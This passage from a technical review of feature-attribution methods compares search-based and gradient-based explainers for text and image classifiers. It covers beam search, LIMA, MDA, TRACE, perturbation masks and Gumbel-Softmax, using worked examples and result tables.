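The search picks A and then B, leaving C for last. The terms for no words and for all three words are −0.30 and 0.30, so they cancel. The total is 0.90, and dividing by 4 gives 0.225, the highest score of the six rankings. The values are now 3, 2 and 1. Subtracting 1.5 from each gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same signs as the occlusion values.

A beam of width 2 would keep both A and B after the first step, then the orderings (A, B) and (B, A) after the second. Both orderings contain the same words, so any continuation adds the same amount to each, and the second place in the beam is wasted. The published algorithm doesn't merge such duplicates, so on longer texts they can take up part of a wide beam.

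The number of model calls follows from the loop. Each extension needs two outputs, one for the words kept and one for the words left over. With a width of 1, there are $L$ extensions in the first step, $L-1$ in the second and so on, which makes $L(L+1)/2$ extensions and $L(L+1)$ calls. A wider beam still starts from a single empty explanation, but from the second step onwards it may extend up to $B$ of them. The total is therefore at most

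$$2L+B\,L(L-1).$$

For 19 words, the search makes 380 calls with a width of 1 and at most 34,238 with a width of 100. Storing outputs avoids some of these calls, since the three-word example makes 12 calls on only eight different texts. The number of calls grows with the square of the length, so a 500-word document needs 250,500 even with a width of 1. For long texts, Zhou and Shah's software can rank sentences instead of words.

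### Results on film reviews

Zhou and Shah tested the algorithm, with a width of 100, on a publicly available RoBERTa classifier and the film-review sentences of SST-2.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
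| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Beam search has the best value in every column, although it maximised only the difference. A ranking can therefore score very well on comprehensiveness without scoring worse on sufficiency, at least on this model.

Beam search is also fast. With a width of 1, it scores 0.697 and takes 0.38 seconds per sentence on one graphics card, while LIME takes 4.75 seconds to reach 0.649. A width of 100 raises the score by only 0.023 and takes 4.37 seconds, more than ten times as long as a width of 1. Zhou and Shah found little improvement beyond a width of about 10. They did not compute the optimum for any sentence, so a better ranking than the one beam search finds may exist.

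The comparison favours beam search because it was the only method that optimised this metric. It does show that a simple algorithm can optimise the metric well enough to beat the heuristics. Judging whether the resulting explanations are more faithful requires other tests, including held-out metrics and planted cues, on which Zhou and Shah report competitive but less uniform results.

Beam search also returns ranks without magnitudes. The values 3, 2 and 1 are equally spaced whether "great" matters slightly more than "superb" or ten times as much, so a ranking can't show whether one word decided the outcome or ten words contributed equally. Zhou and Shah defend this by arguing that there is little good research on what the exact values add for users, that popular software often shows only the top few features, and that the common metrics don't use the values anyway. The last argument is a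 little circular, because it justifies leaving magnitudes out of the explanation on the grounds that the metrics leave them out too.

### Choosing image regions greedily

With a width of 1, beam search becomes greedy search, which picks the feature that helps most at each step without revisiting earlier choices. Greedy search is the usual choice for images. Ranking the 50,176 pixels of a small photograph this way would take about 2.5 billion model calls, so researchers first divide the image into a few dozen regions and rank those.

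How good a greedy ranking is depends on how the regions interact. Let $F(S)$ be the score of a set of regions $S$. The score is submodular if a region adds at least as much to a smaller set as to a larger one that contains it:

$$F(S_a\cup\{\alpha\})-F(S_a)\;\ge\;F(S_b\cup\{\alpha\})-F(S_b)\quad\text{for } S_a\subseteq S_b,\ \alpha\notin S_b.$$

This is a law of diminishing returns. A score is monotone if adding a region never lowers it. When a score has both properties and the empty set scores zero, a standard result guarantees that greedy search comes reasonably close to the optimum.

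The proof is short. Let $F^{*}$ be the best score that any $k$ regions can reach, and let $S_t$ be the set after $t$ greedy steps. Adding all $k$ of the best regions to $S_t$ would raise the score to at least $F^{*}$, because the score is monotone. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least $F^{*}-F(S_t)$, so at least one of these regions gains $\left(F^{*}-F(S_t)\right)/k$ or more by itself. The greedy choice gains at least as much, so each step closes at least a fraction $1/k$ of the remaining gap. After $k$ steps,

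$$F^{*}-F(S_k)\;\le\;\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{k}F^{*}\;\le\;\frac{F^{*}}{e}.$$

Greedy search therefore reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score. The bound holds for every $k$, so it applies at each stage of the ranking.

Real models often break both conditions, as does the model's score on the three-word review. The overlap between "great" and "superb" fits diminishing returns, but "great" adds 0.30 to an empty text and 0.50 to a text containing only "slow", so its contribution grows. The score also isn't monotone, because adding "slow" lowers the probability.

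In 2024, Chen, Liang and colleagues modelled attribution for images as submodular subset selection. The current version of their method, LIMA, presented in *Less is More* (2025), keeps the greedy procedure but assumes neither submodularity nor monotonicity, and they justify it by experiment alone. They also counted how often adding a region lowered the model's response by more than 0.5 as the image was filled in. Each such drop is a clear violation of monotonicity. Drops were more frequent for images that ImageBind had misclassified than for those it had classified correctly. Greedy search may therefore be less reliable when the model is wrong, and wrong predictions are often the ones people most want explained.

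LIMA usually divides an image into 49 regions of similar colour and scores each set of regions on four properties.

| Property | Weight | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 20 | The model represents the kept regions much as it represents the target class |
| Collaboration | 5 | Its representation of the remaining regions is far from the target class |
| Confidence | 0.05 | The model's prediction from the kept regions is not spread over many classes |
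| Effectiveness | 0.01 | The selected regions differ from one another |

The first two properties resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness and have most of the weight. LIMA needs no gradients, but it needs the model's internal feature vectors and, for ordinary classifiers, the weights of the last layer. It therefore needs more access to the model than beam search does, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a black-box method.

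To save time, LIMA fills the ranking from both ends. In each round, it tries all the remaining regions and gives the best one the next place from the front. Of the eight that did worst in that trial, it gives the next place from the back to the one that scores lowest together with the regions already there. Once only nine regions are left, it ranks them in the ordinary way. This takes 805 evaluations of candidate sets, compared with 1,225 for a complete greedy ranking, and at most 1,660 forward passes instead of 2,500. Both counts still grow with the square of the number of regions.

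Chen and colleagues tested LIMA on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The next table gives their results for one version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Grad-ECLIP is an explainer that uses CLIP's gradients and attention.

| Explainer | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Forward passes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.137 | 0.478 | 1 | 0.05 |
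| RISE | 0.162 | 0.535 | 500 | 2.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.281 | 0.359 | 1,000 | 4.3 |
| LIMA | 0.093 | 0.744 | 1,660 | 8.8 |

The improvement in insertion is large, and LIMA also beats the explainers in the table on deletion. The search time depends heavily on the target model, and with LanguageBind, which Chen and colleagues also tested, it was 199 seconds per image. The results also depend on how the image is divided into regions. When they used a segmentation model to outline whole objects, the deletion score on CLIP doubled to 0.191, because some of the segments were too large and the search can only rank segments, not split them.

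LIMA also assigns each region a value. The top region gets a fixed starting value, and each later region gets the previous region's value minus the absolute change in the sum of consistency and collaboration. This rule preserves the order, but a region that changes nothing gets the same value as the region before it, while one that greatly strengthens the prediction gets a much lower value. LIMA's results are correspondingly uneven on µFidelity, a metric that compares the summed values of removed regions with the drop in the model's output. On an ordinary ResNet-101 classifier, LIMA scored 0.420, whereas HSIC-Attribution, an explainer that measures the statistical dependence between random masks and outputs, scored 0.581.

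### Setting magnitudes after the ranking

Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, treat the order and the magnitudes as two separate optimisation problems. They describe their method, MDA, as the first to generate attributions directly from the metrics that evaluate them, although Zhou and Shah had already done this with beam search. MDA explains vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of square patches, usually 196 or 49.

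To fill the top of the ranking, it starts with a blurred image and, at each step, restores the patch that raises the model's confidence most. It stops once the confidence reaches 90% of its value for the original image, which took an average of 48 of the 196 patches for one model and 6.5 of the 49 for another.

MDA orders the remaining patches by running deletion in reverse. It starts from a black image and repeatedly adds the patch that leaves the model's confidence lowest. The patches added early matter least, so reversing the sequence gives the lower part of the ranking. Removing patches from the full image and looking for the biggest drop in confidence works poorly, because the model can often still recognise an object after losing one part of it. Words with similar meanings, such as "great" and "superb", cause the same problem in text.

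The magnitudes come from the confidence curves that this ranking produces. MDA turns the deletion curve upside down so that it rises, then averages it with the insertion curve. The natural value for each patch is the rise in the averaged curve at that patch's step. If the curve for three patches goes from 0 to 0.75, stays at 0.75 and ends at 1, these values are 0.75, 0 and 0.25, which puts the third patch above the second and contradicts the ranking. MDA therefore uses the nearest curve, in squared distance, whose steps never get larger. Here that curve is 0, 0.70, 0.85, 1, with steps of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. To break the tie between the last two patches, MDA multiplies step $i$ of $N$ by $1+(N-i)/N$, which gives final values of about 1.17, 0.20 and 0.15.

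These values contain more information than equally spaced ranks, but they are a compromise that gives the ranking priority over the measured effects. In the example, the second patch had no measured effect but still ends up above the third, which raised the curve by 0.25.

On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a model with 196 patches, MDA scored 0.856 on insertion, while TIS, the best of seven other explainers, scored 0.761. MDA also led on insertion minus deletion, by 0.624 to 0.565. But on deletion alone, where lower is better, MDA scored 0.232 and TIS 0.196. Walker and colleagues attribute the worse deletion score to the joint objective, and a test on 100 images supports this explanation.

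| What MDA optimises | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion only | 0.888 | 0.501 | 0.387 |
| Deletion only | 0.710 | 0.151 | 0.559 |
| Both | 0.864 | 0.259 | 0.605 |

The ranking that does best on one score does poorly on the other, a much sharper conflict than Zhou and Shah found in text. One likely reason is that insertion here removes content by blurring it, while deletion uses black patches.

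The top-ranked patches can also cover very little of the object. In one photograph of an elephant, MDA mainly highlights the tusks, because they are enough for the model to classify the image and the remaining patches add almost nothing to the curve. A user can blend in a second set of values that spreads importance over more of the animal, but this lowers the score.

Trying every remaining patch at each step would be slow, since a complete greedy ranking of 196 patches takes 19,306 forward passes. MDA therefore uses a ranking from another explainer, Bi-Attn, and considers only the 28 most promising patches in that ranking at each step. Even so, it takes 13.3 seconds per image on the larger model with 196 patches, while Bi-Attn takes 0.2 seconds. Bi-Attn uses the model's attention and gradients, so MDA is not purely black-box in its default form. In the examples Walker and colleagues show,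 other starting rankings lead to similar results, and MDA can also run without a starting ranking.

### Starting the search in a better place

Greedy search adds one region at a time, so it can miss regions that raise the model's confidence only in combination. Suppose a model recognises a bicycle only when both wheels are visible. Neither wheel raises the confidence on its own, so the search may begin with a piece of road instead. A wider beam keeps more candidates at each step, but this helps only if one of the wheels is among those kept after the first.

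Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, first find a good group of regions and then use an ordinary search to rank the rest. They describe the ordering from greedy search as provably good, but the 63% guarantee does not apply to scores that break its conditions, which leaves room for improvement.

They propose two ways to find the group. CoPAIR merges neighbouring regions into larger blocks, tests every block, and then tests all pairs of the best blocks. TRACE samples many sets of exactly $k$ individual regions, keeps the highest-scoring sets, and makes the regions in them more likely to be sampled in the next round. This is the cross-entropy method, a general technique for optimisation by repeated sampling. In either case, a greedy search then orders the regions within the group, keeps only as many as needed to reach 80%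 of the group's score, and returns the rest to the pool.

The next table shows insertion and deletion scores on correctly classified images for a version of CLIP built on ResNet-101, with each image divided into about 64 regions. PhaseWin is a search that needs less computation, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of regions. The counts include the passes used to find the starting group.

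| Search | Insertion | Deletion | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.668 | 0.046 | 4,080 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 | 3,580 |
| PhaseWin | 0.569 | 0.050 | 1,790 |
| CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 0.669 | 0.078 | 1,670 |

From a good starting point, PhaseWin matches the insertion score of greedy search with about 40% of the forward passes. CoPAIR followed by greedy search gave the best insertion score on this model, 0.704, using 3,390 passes. On a larger CLIP model, TRACE followed by greedy search raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868, again with fewer passes than greedy search alone.

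Deletion, however, gets worse in every row with a starting group. TRACE scores its candidate sets in these experiments only by how well they preserve the prediction, so it doesn't favour regions whose removal would destroy that prediction. When deletion is subtracted from insertion, TRACE followed by greedy search scores slightly lower than plain greedy search, at 0.613 against 0.622, and at 0.706 against 0.711 on the ordinary ResNet-101 classifier. Gu and colleagues emphasise insertion when they call their results a new state of the art. On these two models, the starting group from TRACE saves some computation but doesn't improve the ranking by the combined score.

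### When partial scores are no help

Beam search and greedy search need to score an explanation before it is complete. If a metric gives no useful score to an unfinished explanation, the search has to compare complete candidates instead.

Zhou and Shah suggest simulated annealing for such metrics. This method makes random changes to the ranking and accepts every change that improves the score. If a change lowers the score by $d$, it accepts the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls during the search. For example, moving from A, B, C to B, A, C in the film review lowers the score by 0.025. The search accepts this change 61% of the time at a temperature of 0.05, but less than 1% of the time at 0.005. It can therefore move away from a mediocre ranking early on, while later it rarely accepts a worse one. Zhou and other colleagues used such a procedure in 2021 to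 find the best order for acquiring training data, but Zhou and Shah did not test it on explanations.

Genetic search keeps a population of complete rankings, combines parts of good ones and adds random changes. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. It suits cases where each evaluation takes a lot of computation and there are only a few numbers to tune, such as the weights for combining several attributions. It is harder to apply to an ordering of 49 regions. Both methods need only the final score of each candidate, so they can be used with any metric.

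TRACE is a documented case of searching over whole candidates, as is the parallel local search of Hase, Xie and Bansal, which improves several complete explanations side by side. TRACE records how often each region appears in the best sets and mixes this frequency with the average for all regions,

$$\tilde p_i=(1-\lambda)\,\hat p_i+\lambda\,\frac{k}{n},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of the best sets that contain region $i$, $n$ is the number of regions, and $\lambda$ is a small number. The second term keeps every region in play, so that one unlucky round does not eliminate a useful region for good. The number of model calls is the number of rounds times the number of samples per round, however many regions the image has.

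Gu and colleagues also used these sets as explanations without any ranking. They took questions that a vision-language model had answered wrongly about the objects in an image, and checked whether the model answered correctly when it was given only the selected regions. With TRACE, it did so in 255 of 270 cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. With IGOS++, the best explainer that did not use search, the counts were 196 and 211, even though Gu and colleagues tried a series of region sets for each question. The result shows that a small part of the image is often enough to produce the right answer. It is weaker evidence about what caused the wrong one, because hiding most of an image can change an answer for many reasons.

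The approach has its own drawbacks. The user must choose $k$ in advance, repeated runs can return different sets, and the result is only the best of the sets sampled.

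## Optimising with gradients, and how it compares with search

A search has to run the target model again for every change it tests. In gradient optimisation, one backward pass through the model gives the derivative of the score with respect to every feature, so a step takes about as long for 50,176 pixels as for 49 regions. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but a feature is either in the input or out of it, so gradient methods allow features to be partly present.

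### Learning a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, introduced the approach for image classifiers. They give each pixel $u$ a weight $m_u$ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 leaves the pixel as it is, 0 replaces it with a heavily blurred version, and values in between blur it partly. They then look for the smallest region whose blurring makes the classifier lose confidence in its answer. If $\Phi(x;m)$ is the image after blurring, the objective is

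$$\min_{m}\; f(\Phi(x;m))+\lambda_1\sum_u(1-m_u)+\lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m_u\rVert^{3}.$$

The first term is the probability of the class, which should fall. The second penalises the size of the blurred region, and the third penalises roughness, meaning differences between the weights of neighbouring pixels. Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. In the preservation game, the optimiser looks for the smallest region that keeps the probability high. The two games correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but for a single set of pixels instead of a whole ranking.

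For the classifier GoogLeNet, the procedure has four steps.

1. Start from a small blurred disc in the centre of the image, just large enough to remove nearly all the confidence that blurring the whole image would remove.
2. Enlarge the mask, which has only 28 × 28 weights, to the size of the image, and apply it after shifting the image by a few pixels at random.
3. Run the classifier, compute the derivatives of the objective and adjust all 784 weights.
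4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 300 rounds.

The random shifts, the coarse grid and the roughness penalty all restrict the mask, because an unrestricted mask can lower the probability through sharp patterns that cause errors in the network, instead of by hiding the object.

Anyone can check such an explanation by editing the image. In one photograph of a truck, another explainer highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box there raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box chosen from the learned mask lowered the probability sharply.

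The penalties are harder to justify. Probability, area and roughness have no common unit, so there is no clear way to choose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and different values give different masks. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) therefore fixes the area in advance and looks for the mask of that size that keeps the model's output highest. The method enforces the area by sorting the mask's weights and comparing them with a list of zeros followed by the right number of ones. Suppose four pixels have weights of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and half of them should stay. The sorted list is 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, the target is 0, 0, 1, 1, and the squared differences add up to 0.22. Gradient descent on this sum pushes the two largest weights towards 1 and the other two towards 0, so the mask ends up with the right size and nearly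 binary values.

They compute masks covering 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image and select the smallest one that keeps the output at least as high as on the original image. They call this mask extremal because no smaller mask keeps the output that high. That holds only if the optimiser has found the best mask of each size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. The method is also slow, since each mask takes 1,600 steps and the six sizes together take 9,600, each with a forward and a backward pass.

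A minimal mask can leave out features that the model uses. Hase and colleagues discuss De Cao and colleagues' example of a model that reports whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to get the answer "more 8s", so it is the smallest sufficient explanation, even though the model counts every 8 and every 1. De Cao and colleagues consider this a fault of searching for explanations. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault is in the objective, and that anyone who can define what it means for a model to use a feature can search for that instead. This is a convincing defence of search, but it does not supply the definition. Without one, extremal masks and other minimal explanations show which features are enough for the output, and these may be far fewer than the features the model used.

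### A gradient for the three-word review

The film review with "great", "superb" and "slow" shows what the derivatives measure. Suppose the three words are included independently, with probabilities equal to their weights $a$, $b$ and $c$. Let $F(a,b,c)$ be the classifier's average probability of "positive" over the resulting texts. If every weight is 0.5, all eight texts are equally likely and $F$ is 0.6625.

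The derivative with respect to $a$ is the average effect of adding "great" to the four texts without it, which are the empty text, "superb", "slow" and "superb slow":

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}=\frac{(0.80-0.50)+(0.90-0.80)+(0.70-0.20)+(0.80-0.60)}{4}=0.275.$$

The same calculation gives 0.225 for "superb" and −0.175 for "slow". These numbers are the Banzhaf values of the three words, which are related to the Shapley values that SHAP is based on. Banzhaf values give equal weight to every text, whereas Shapley values give equal weight to every order of adding words. SHAP's values for the review were similar, at 0.267, 0.217 and −0.183.

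A penalty of $\lambda$ for each word kept determines the size of the best explanation. Keeping "great superb" scores $0.90-2\lambda$, keeping either word alone scores $0.80-\lambda$, and keeping nothing scores 0.50. The pair is best if $\lambda$ is below 0.10, a single word is best between 0.10 and 0.30, and keeping nothing is best above 0.30. At $\lambda=0.20$, "great" and "superb" tie for best. Starting from equal weights, gradient ascent ends with "great" alone, because its derivative is larger at first and each word becomes less useful as the weight of the other rises. If "superb" starts with a weight of 0.8 and "great" with 0.2, gradient ascent ends with "superb" alone. Either way, the user sees only one word and can't tell that the other would have scored the same.

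In practice, a mask method multiplies each word's embedding by its weight, or partly blurs each pixel, and runs the network once on the result instead of averaging over complete texts. The eight probabilities in the table do not determine what the network returns for a half-strength "great". For example, subtracting $a(1-a)b$ from $F$ changes none of the eight entries, because $a(1-a)$ is zero whenever "great" is fully present or fully absent. But when all the weights are 0.5, it changes the derivative for "superb" from 0.225 to −0.025. Two networks could therefore agree on all eight texts and still give gradients with opposite signs.

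Half-strength inputs are therefore one kind of off-distribution input. They are probably less of a problem for images than for text, because a slightly blurred photograph is still a plausible image, while a half-strength word doesn't correspond to any real word. They also matter less once the weights are near 0 or 1, but by then the early gradients have already influenced which features are kept.

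### Keeping the mask discrete

Gumbel-Softmax sampling lets the optimiser work with complete words. Each word has an adjustable score $\theta$, which sets the probability of keeping it at $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. To decide whether the word stays in a particular round, the method draws two random numbers, $g_1$ and $g_0$, from the Gumbel distribution and keeps the word if $\theta+g_1$ is larger than $g_0$. This gives exactly the right probability, but it is still a yes-or-no decision without a useful derivative. The relaxation replaces it with

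$$e=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(\theta+g_1-g_0)/\tau\right)},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. The result varies smoothly with $\theta$, and at low temperatures it is nearly always close to 0 or 1. To keep the mask strictly discrete, one can round $e$ for the forward pass and use the derivative of the smooth version in the backward pass.

The choice of temperature is a compromise between making $e$ nearly binary and keeping the gradient useful. If $\theta$ is 0 and $g_1-g_0$ is 1, a temperature of 1 gives $e=0.73$ and a derivative of about 0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, $e$ is 0.99995, so the word is almost completely present, but the derivative is only about 0.0005. Most of the gradient then comes from the few samples near the threshold.

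Rounding solves only part of the half-strength problem. The network now receives real texts, but the backward pass still measures how the network's output would change if a word were made very slightly weaker, which can differ from the effect of removing the word.

Both kinds of mask select a set of features, but comprehensiveness usually scores a full ranking of them. Optimising a ranking by gradient descent requires a soft ranking, which replaces sorting with a smooth approximation.

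### Estimating gradients from outputs

Gradients can also be estimated without a backward pass, by changing the input at random and recording how the output varies. The best-known method is the likelihood-ratio or score-function estimator. For the film review with weights of 0.5, it draws a random text and computes the classifier's probability. Each word's estimate is that probability multiplied by 2 if the word is in the text, or by −2 if it is missing. For the text "great superb", which has a probability of 0.9, the estimates are 1.8, 1.8 and −1.8. Averaged over all eight texts, they are exactly 0.275, 0.225 and −0.175. The half-strength problem disappears because each word is either fully present or absent in every text the method uses.

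The drawback is that the estimates have high variance. A single draw estimates the value for "great" with a standard deviation of 1.36, about five times the value itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.05, the gap between "great" and "superb", would take 744 draws. Subtracting the average output, 0.6625, from every probability before multiplying lowers the standard deviation to 0.32 and the number of draws to 42. The expected result does not change, because the factors 2 and −2 cancel on average.

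Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, apply the idea to pixels. They add Gaussian noise $z_i$ with standard deviation $\nu$ to the image and use

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\nu^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x+z_i)\,z_i.$$

They prove that the expected value of $\hat g$ is the average gradient over the noisy images, which approaches the true gradient as the noise shrinks.

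A linear model shows why the method has trouble with large images. If the output is $f_0$ for the original image and the true gradient is $w$, the variance of one sample for pixel value $j$ is

$$\frac{f_0^2}{\nu^2}+\lVert w\rVert^2+w_j^2.$$

The first term grows as the noise shrinks, so using less noise to reduce the bias increases the variance. With an output of 0.8 and noise of 0.1, this term is 64, and estimating a derivative to within a standard error of 0.01 takes 640,000 passes. Subtracting the original output from every sample removes this term. The second term adds up the squared derivatives of all the pixel values, so it grows with the size of the image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each has a derivative of 0.01, the same precision still takes about 150,000 passes, roughly as many as it takes to change each value in turn.

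To reduce the variance, Zhang and colleagues add noise to one random rectangle at a time. They prove that this helps if each pixel receives noise as often as it would if noise were added to the whole image. But if each rectangle covers a quarter of the image, this takes four times as many passes. For a linear model with evenly spread derivatives, the extra passes account for the whole improvement. The rectangles might still help with a nonlinear model.

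SPSA is a related technique that changes every feature slightly up or down at random and compares the outputs. *Self Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) uses it in a variant of integrated gradients.

FreeMCG needs fewer samples because it restricts the directions it explores. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to produce realistic variations of the input. Kim, Chung and colleagues described the method in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (2024), which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025.

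1. Make several copies of the photograph and add a different amount of noise to each.
2. Remove the noise from each copy in one step with the diffusion model, which gives a set of slightly different but plausible images.
3. Run the target model on all of them and record its raw score for every class.
4. For each pixel, compute the covariance between its value and each class score, then combine these covariances, with a positive weight for the predicted class and negative weights for the others.

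This borrows from ensemble Kalman methods. *Ensemble Kalman Inversion* (Kovachki and Stuart, 2018) describes them as approximate gradient descent that uses differences within a group of samples instead of derivatives. If the images stay close together, the result is approximately the true gradient multiplied by the covariance matrix of the pixels. The multiplication removes directions in which realistic images don't vary, and with them much of the noise that makes ordinary gradients hard to read.

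But the result describes the diffusion model as well as the target model. Suppose a classifier uses only the first of two pixels, so its gradient is (1, 0). If each pixel has a variance of 1 among the generated images and their covariance is 0.9, FreeMCG returns (1, 0.9). The second pixel gets nearly as much credit as the first, even though the classifier ignores it.

Kim and colleagues tested FreeMCG on ImageNet photographs and chest X-rays with a ResNet-50 classifier. They removed pixels in order of importance, filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels. The classifier's performance fell faster with FreeMCG's ranking than with rankings from the plain gradient, integrated gradients or gradient-times-input. It fell faster still with SHAP, which also needs only the model's outputs and which Kim and colleagues treat as the reference to aim for. They also used the estimated gradients to alter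 photographs so that the classifier would assign them to a chosen class. This succeeded for 51.5% of the images, compared with 85.8% and 61.7% for two methods with access to the real gradients, but people rated FreeMCG's changes as more meaningful.

Zhang et al. and Kim et al. use their estimates as attributions or to alter images. Either estimator could also be used to optimise a mask, but its variance would then affect every step.

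### Gradients and search on the same budget

Researchers often compare explainers without accounting for how much computation each one uses. Hase and colleagues fixed a budget of about 1,000 passes through the model, counting both forward and backward passes, and compared eight main methods on BERT-Base. They trained ten models on each dataset and explained 500 test examples. Each explanation was a set of 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens, and they averaged the scores over the four sizes. They removed tokens using the attention mask.

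Three of the methods already existed. LIME used its budget for random samples around the input, and integrated gradients used its budget for 498 pairs of forward and backward passes. Anchors, by Ribeiro and colleagues, looks for a small set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction when the other words change. Hase and colleagues added five more methods.

- **Gradient Search** gives each word a score and samples discrete masks with Gumbel-Softmax. After each sample, it adjusts the scores by gradient descent on a prediction loss plus a penalty for keeping too many or too few words.
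- **Taylor Search** uses the gradient to predict which swap of a kept word for a hidden one would help most, and carries out the most promising swaps in a small beam search.
- **Random Search** tries random sets of the right size and returns the best.
- **Ordered Search** spends a quarter of the budget on LIME, then tries sets in the order in which LIME's values favour them.
- **Parallel Local Search** starts ten searches from random sets and gives each 100 passes. At each step, it swaps a kept word for a hidden one, continuing at random until it reaches a set that none of the ten has tried. It moves to the new set only if the score improves.

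In the film review, a Taylor step might start from the text "slow", with a probability of 0.20. If the network followed $F$ exactly, the derivatives there would be 0.5 for "great" and −0.3 for "slow", which gives a predicted gain of 0.8 from replacing "slow" with "great". The real gain is only 0.6, because the prediction ignores the interaction between removing one word and adding the other.

The next table gives sufficiency on ordinarily trained models, in percentage points, where lower is better. The average text length is about 24 words in SNLI, 120 in BoolQ, 300 in FEVER and MultiRC, and 480 in Evidence Inference.

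| Method | SNLI | BoolQ | FEVER | MultiRC | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 2.15 | −0.24 | −5.20 | −16.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 20.78 | 9.72 | 13.19 | 1.22 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 11.98 | 6.19 | 5.40 | 7.08 |
| Gradient Search | 17.55 | 5.12 | 0.66 | −0.09 | −10.57 |
| Taylor Search | 6.91 | 6.01 | 4.17 | 7.54 | −4.55 |
| Ordered Search | −1.45 | 0.09 | −1.26 | −6.43 | −16.80 |
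| Random Search | −1.54 | −0.58 | −1.51 | −7.42 | −17.05 |
| Parallel Local Search | −1.65 | −1.17 | −2.04 | −10.17 | −20.76 |

Comprehensiveness, where higher is better, gives a similar picture.

| Method | SNLI | BoolQ | FEVER | MultiRC | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 82.18 | 52.02 | 33.86 | 39.75 | 47.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 34.01 | 16.80 | 17.81 | 15.53 | 26.51 |
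| Anchors | 55.72 | 29.87 | 20.82 | 24.53 | 25.01 |
| Gradient Search | 53.15 | 30.04 | 19.26 | 20.16 | 31.73 |
| Taylor Search | 73.20 | 46.32 | 24.51 | 30.76 | 41.95 |
| Ordered Search | 87.78 | 51.59 | 31.79 | 35.70 | 45.37 |
| Random Search | 87.36 | 55.78 | 32.47 | 35.29 | 42.81 |
| Parallel Local Search | 87.95 | 72.78 | 37.72 | 39.95 | 56.31 |

Parallel Local Search has the best score in every column, although its lead of 0.20 over LIME on MultiRC comprehensiveness is well within the margin of error. Gradient Search and Taylor Search, the two searches that use gradients, score worse than Random Search in all ten columns.

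The paper's formulas use arg max for sufficiency and arg min for comprehensiveness, the reverse of the directions given in its text. The Taylor Search formula is also reversed if, as the text says, its gradient is that of a loss to be minimised. The reported scores follow the directions in the text, so the mistake is probably only in the notation.

Random Search does so well on SNLI because there are few sets to try. A text of 24 words has 276 sets of two words and 2,024 sets of three, so 1,000 random draws cover much of the range of smallest sets. Parallel Local Search does better on longer texts, by 17 points of comprehensiveness on BoolQ. For very short film reviews, Hase and colleagues could also check every possible set. Parallel Local Search matched the best possible sufficiency there, −0.91, and reached a comprehensiveness of 56.28 out of a possible 56.29.

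The search methods could use up to four times as many passes as LIME in total, because they were allowed 1,000 for each of the four set sizes, whereas LIME used 1,000 once and applied the same ranking to all four. When Hase and colleagues gave the search methods 250 passes per size, matching LIME's total, search was significantly better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME was better in 8. With this smaller budget, LIME led on comprehensiveness for FEVER, MultiRC and Evidence Inference.

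Gradient Search had its own disadvantages. Each update takes two passes, so it gets fewer than 500 updates, each based on a single random mask. Hase and colleagues tuned it on BoolQ's sufficiency scores, with a target of keeping 5% of the words, which may partly explain its poor comprehensiveness elsewhere. It also took about 10 hours for 500 Evidence Inference examples at one set size, compared with 5 hours for Parallel Local Search, because its updates must run one after another. The experiment shows only that this version of gradient optimisation does worse than simple search.

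Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison on models trained with masked inputs. On SNLI, Parallel Local Search still led, with a sufficiency of 14.16 and a comprehensiveness of 86.18, while Gradient Search scored 33.98 and 49.36. Sufficiency was much worse than on ordinary models, which suggests that part of the earlier success came from those models' erratic behaviour on texts with most words hidden.

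### Larger models and images

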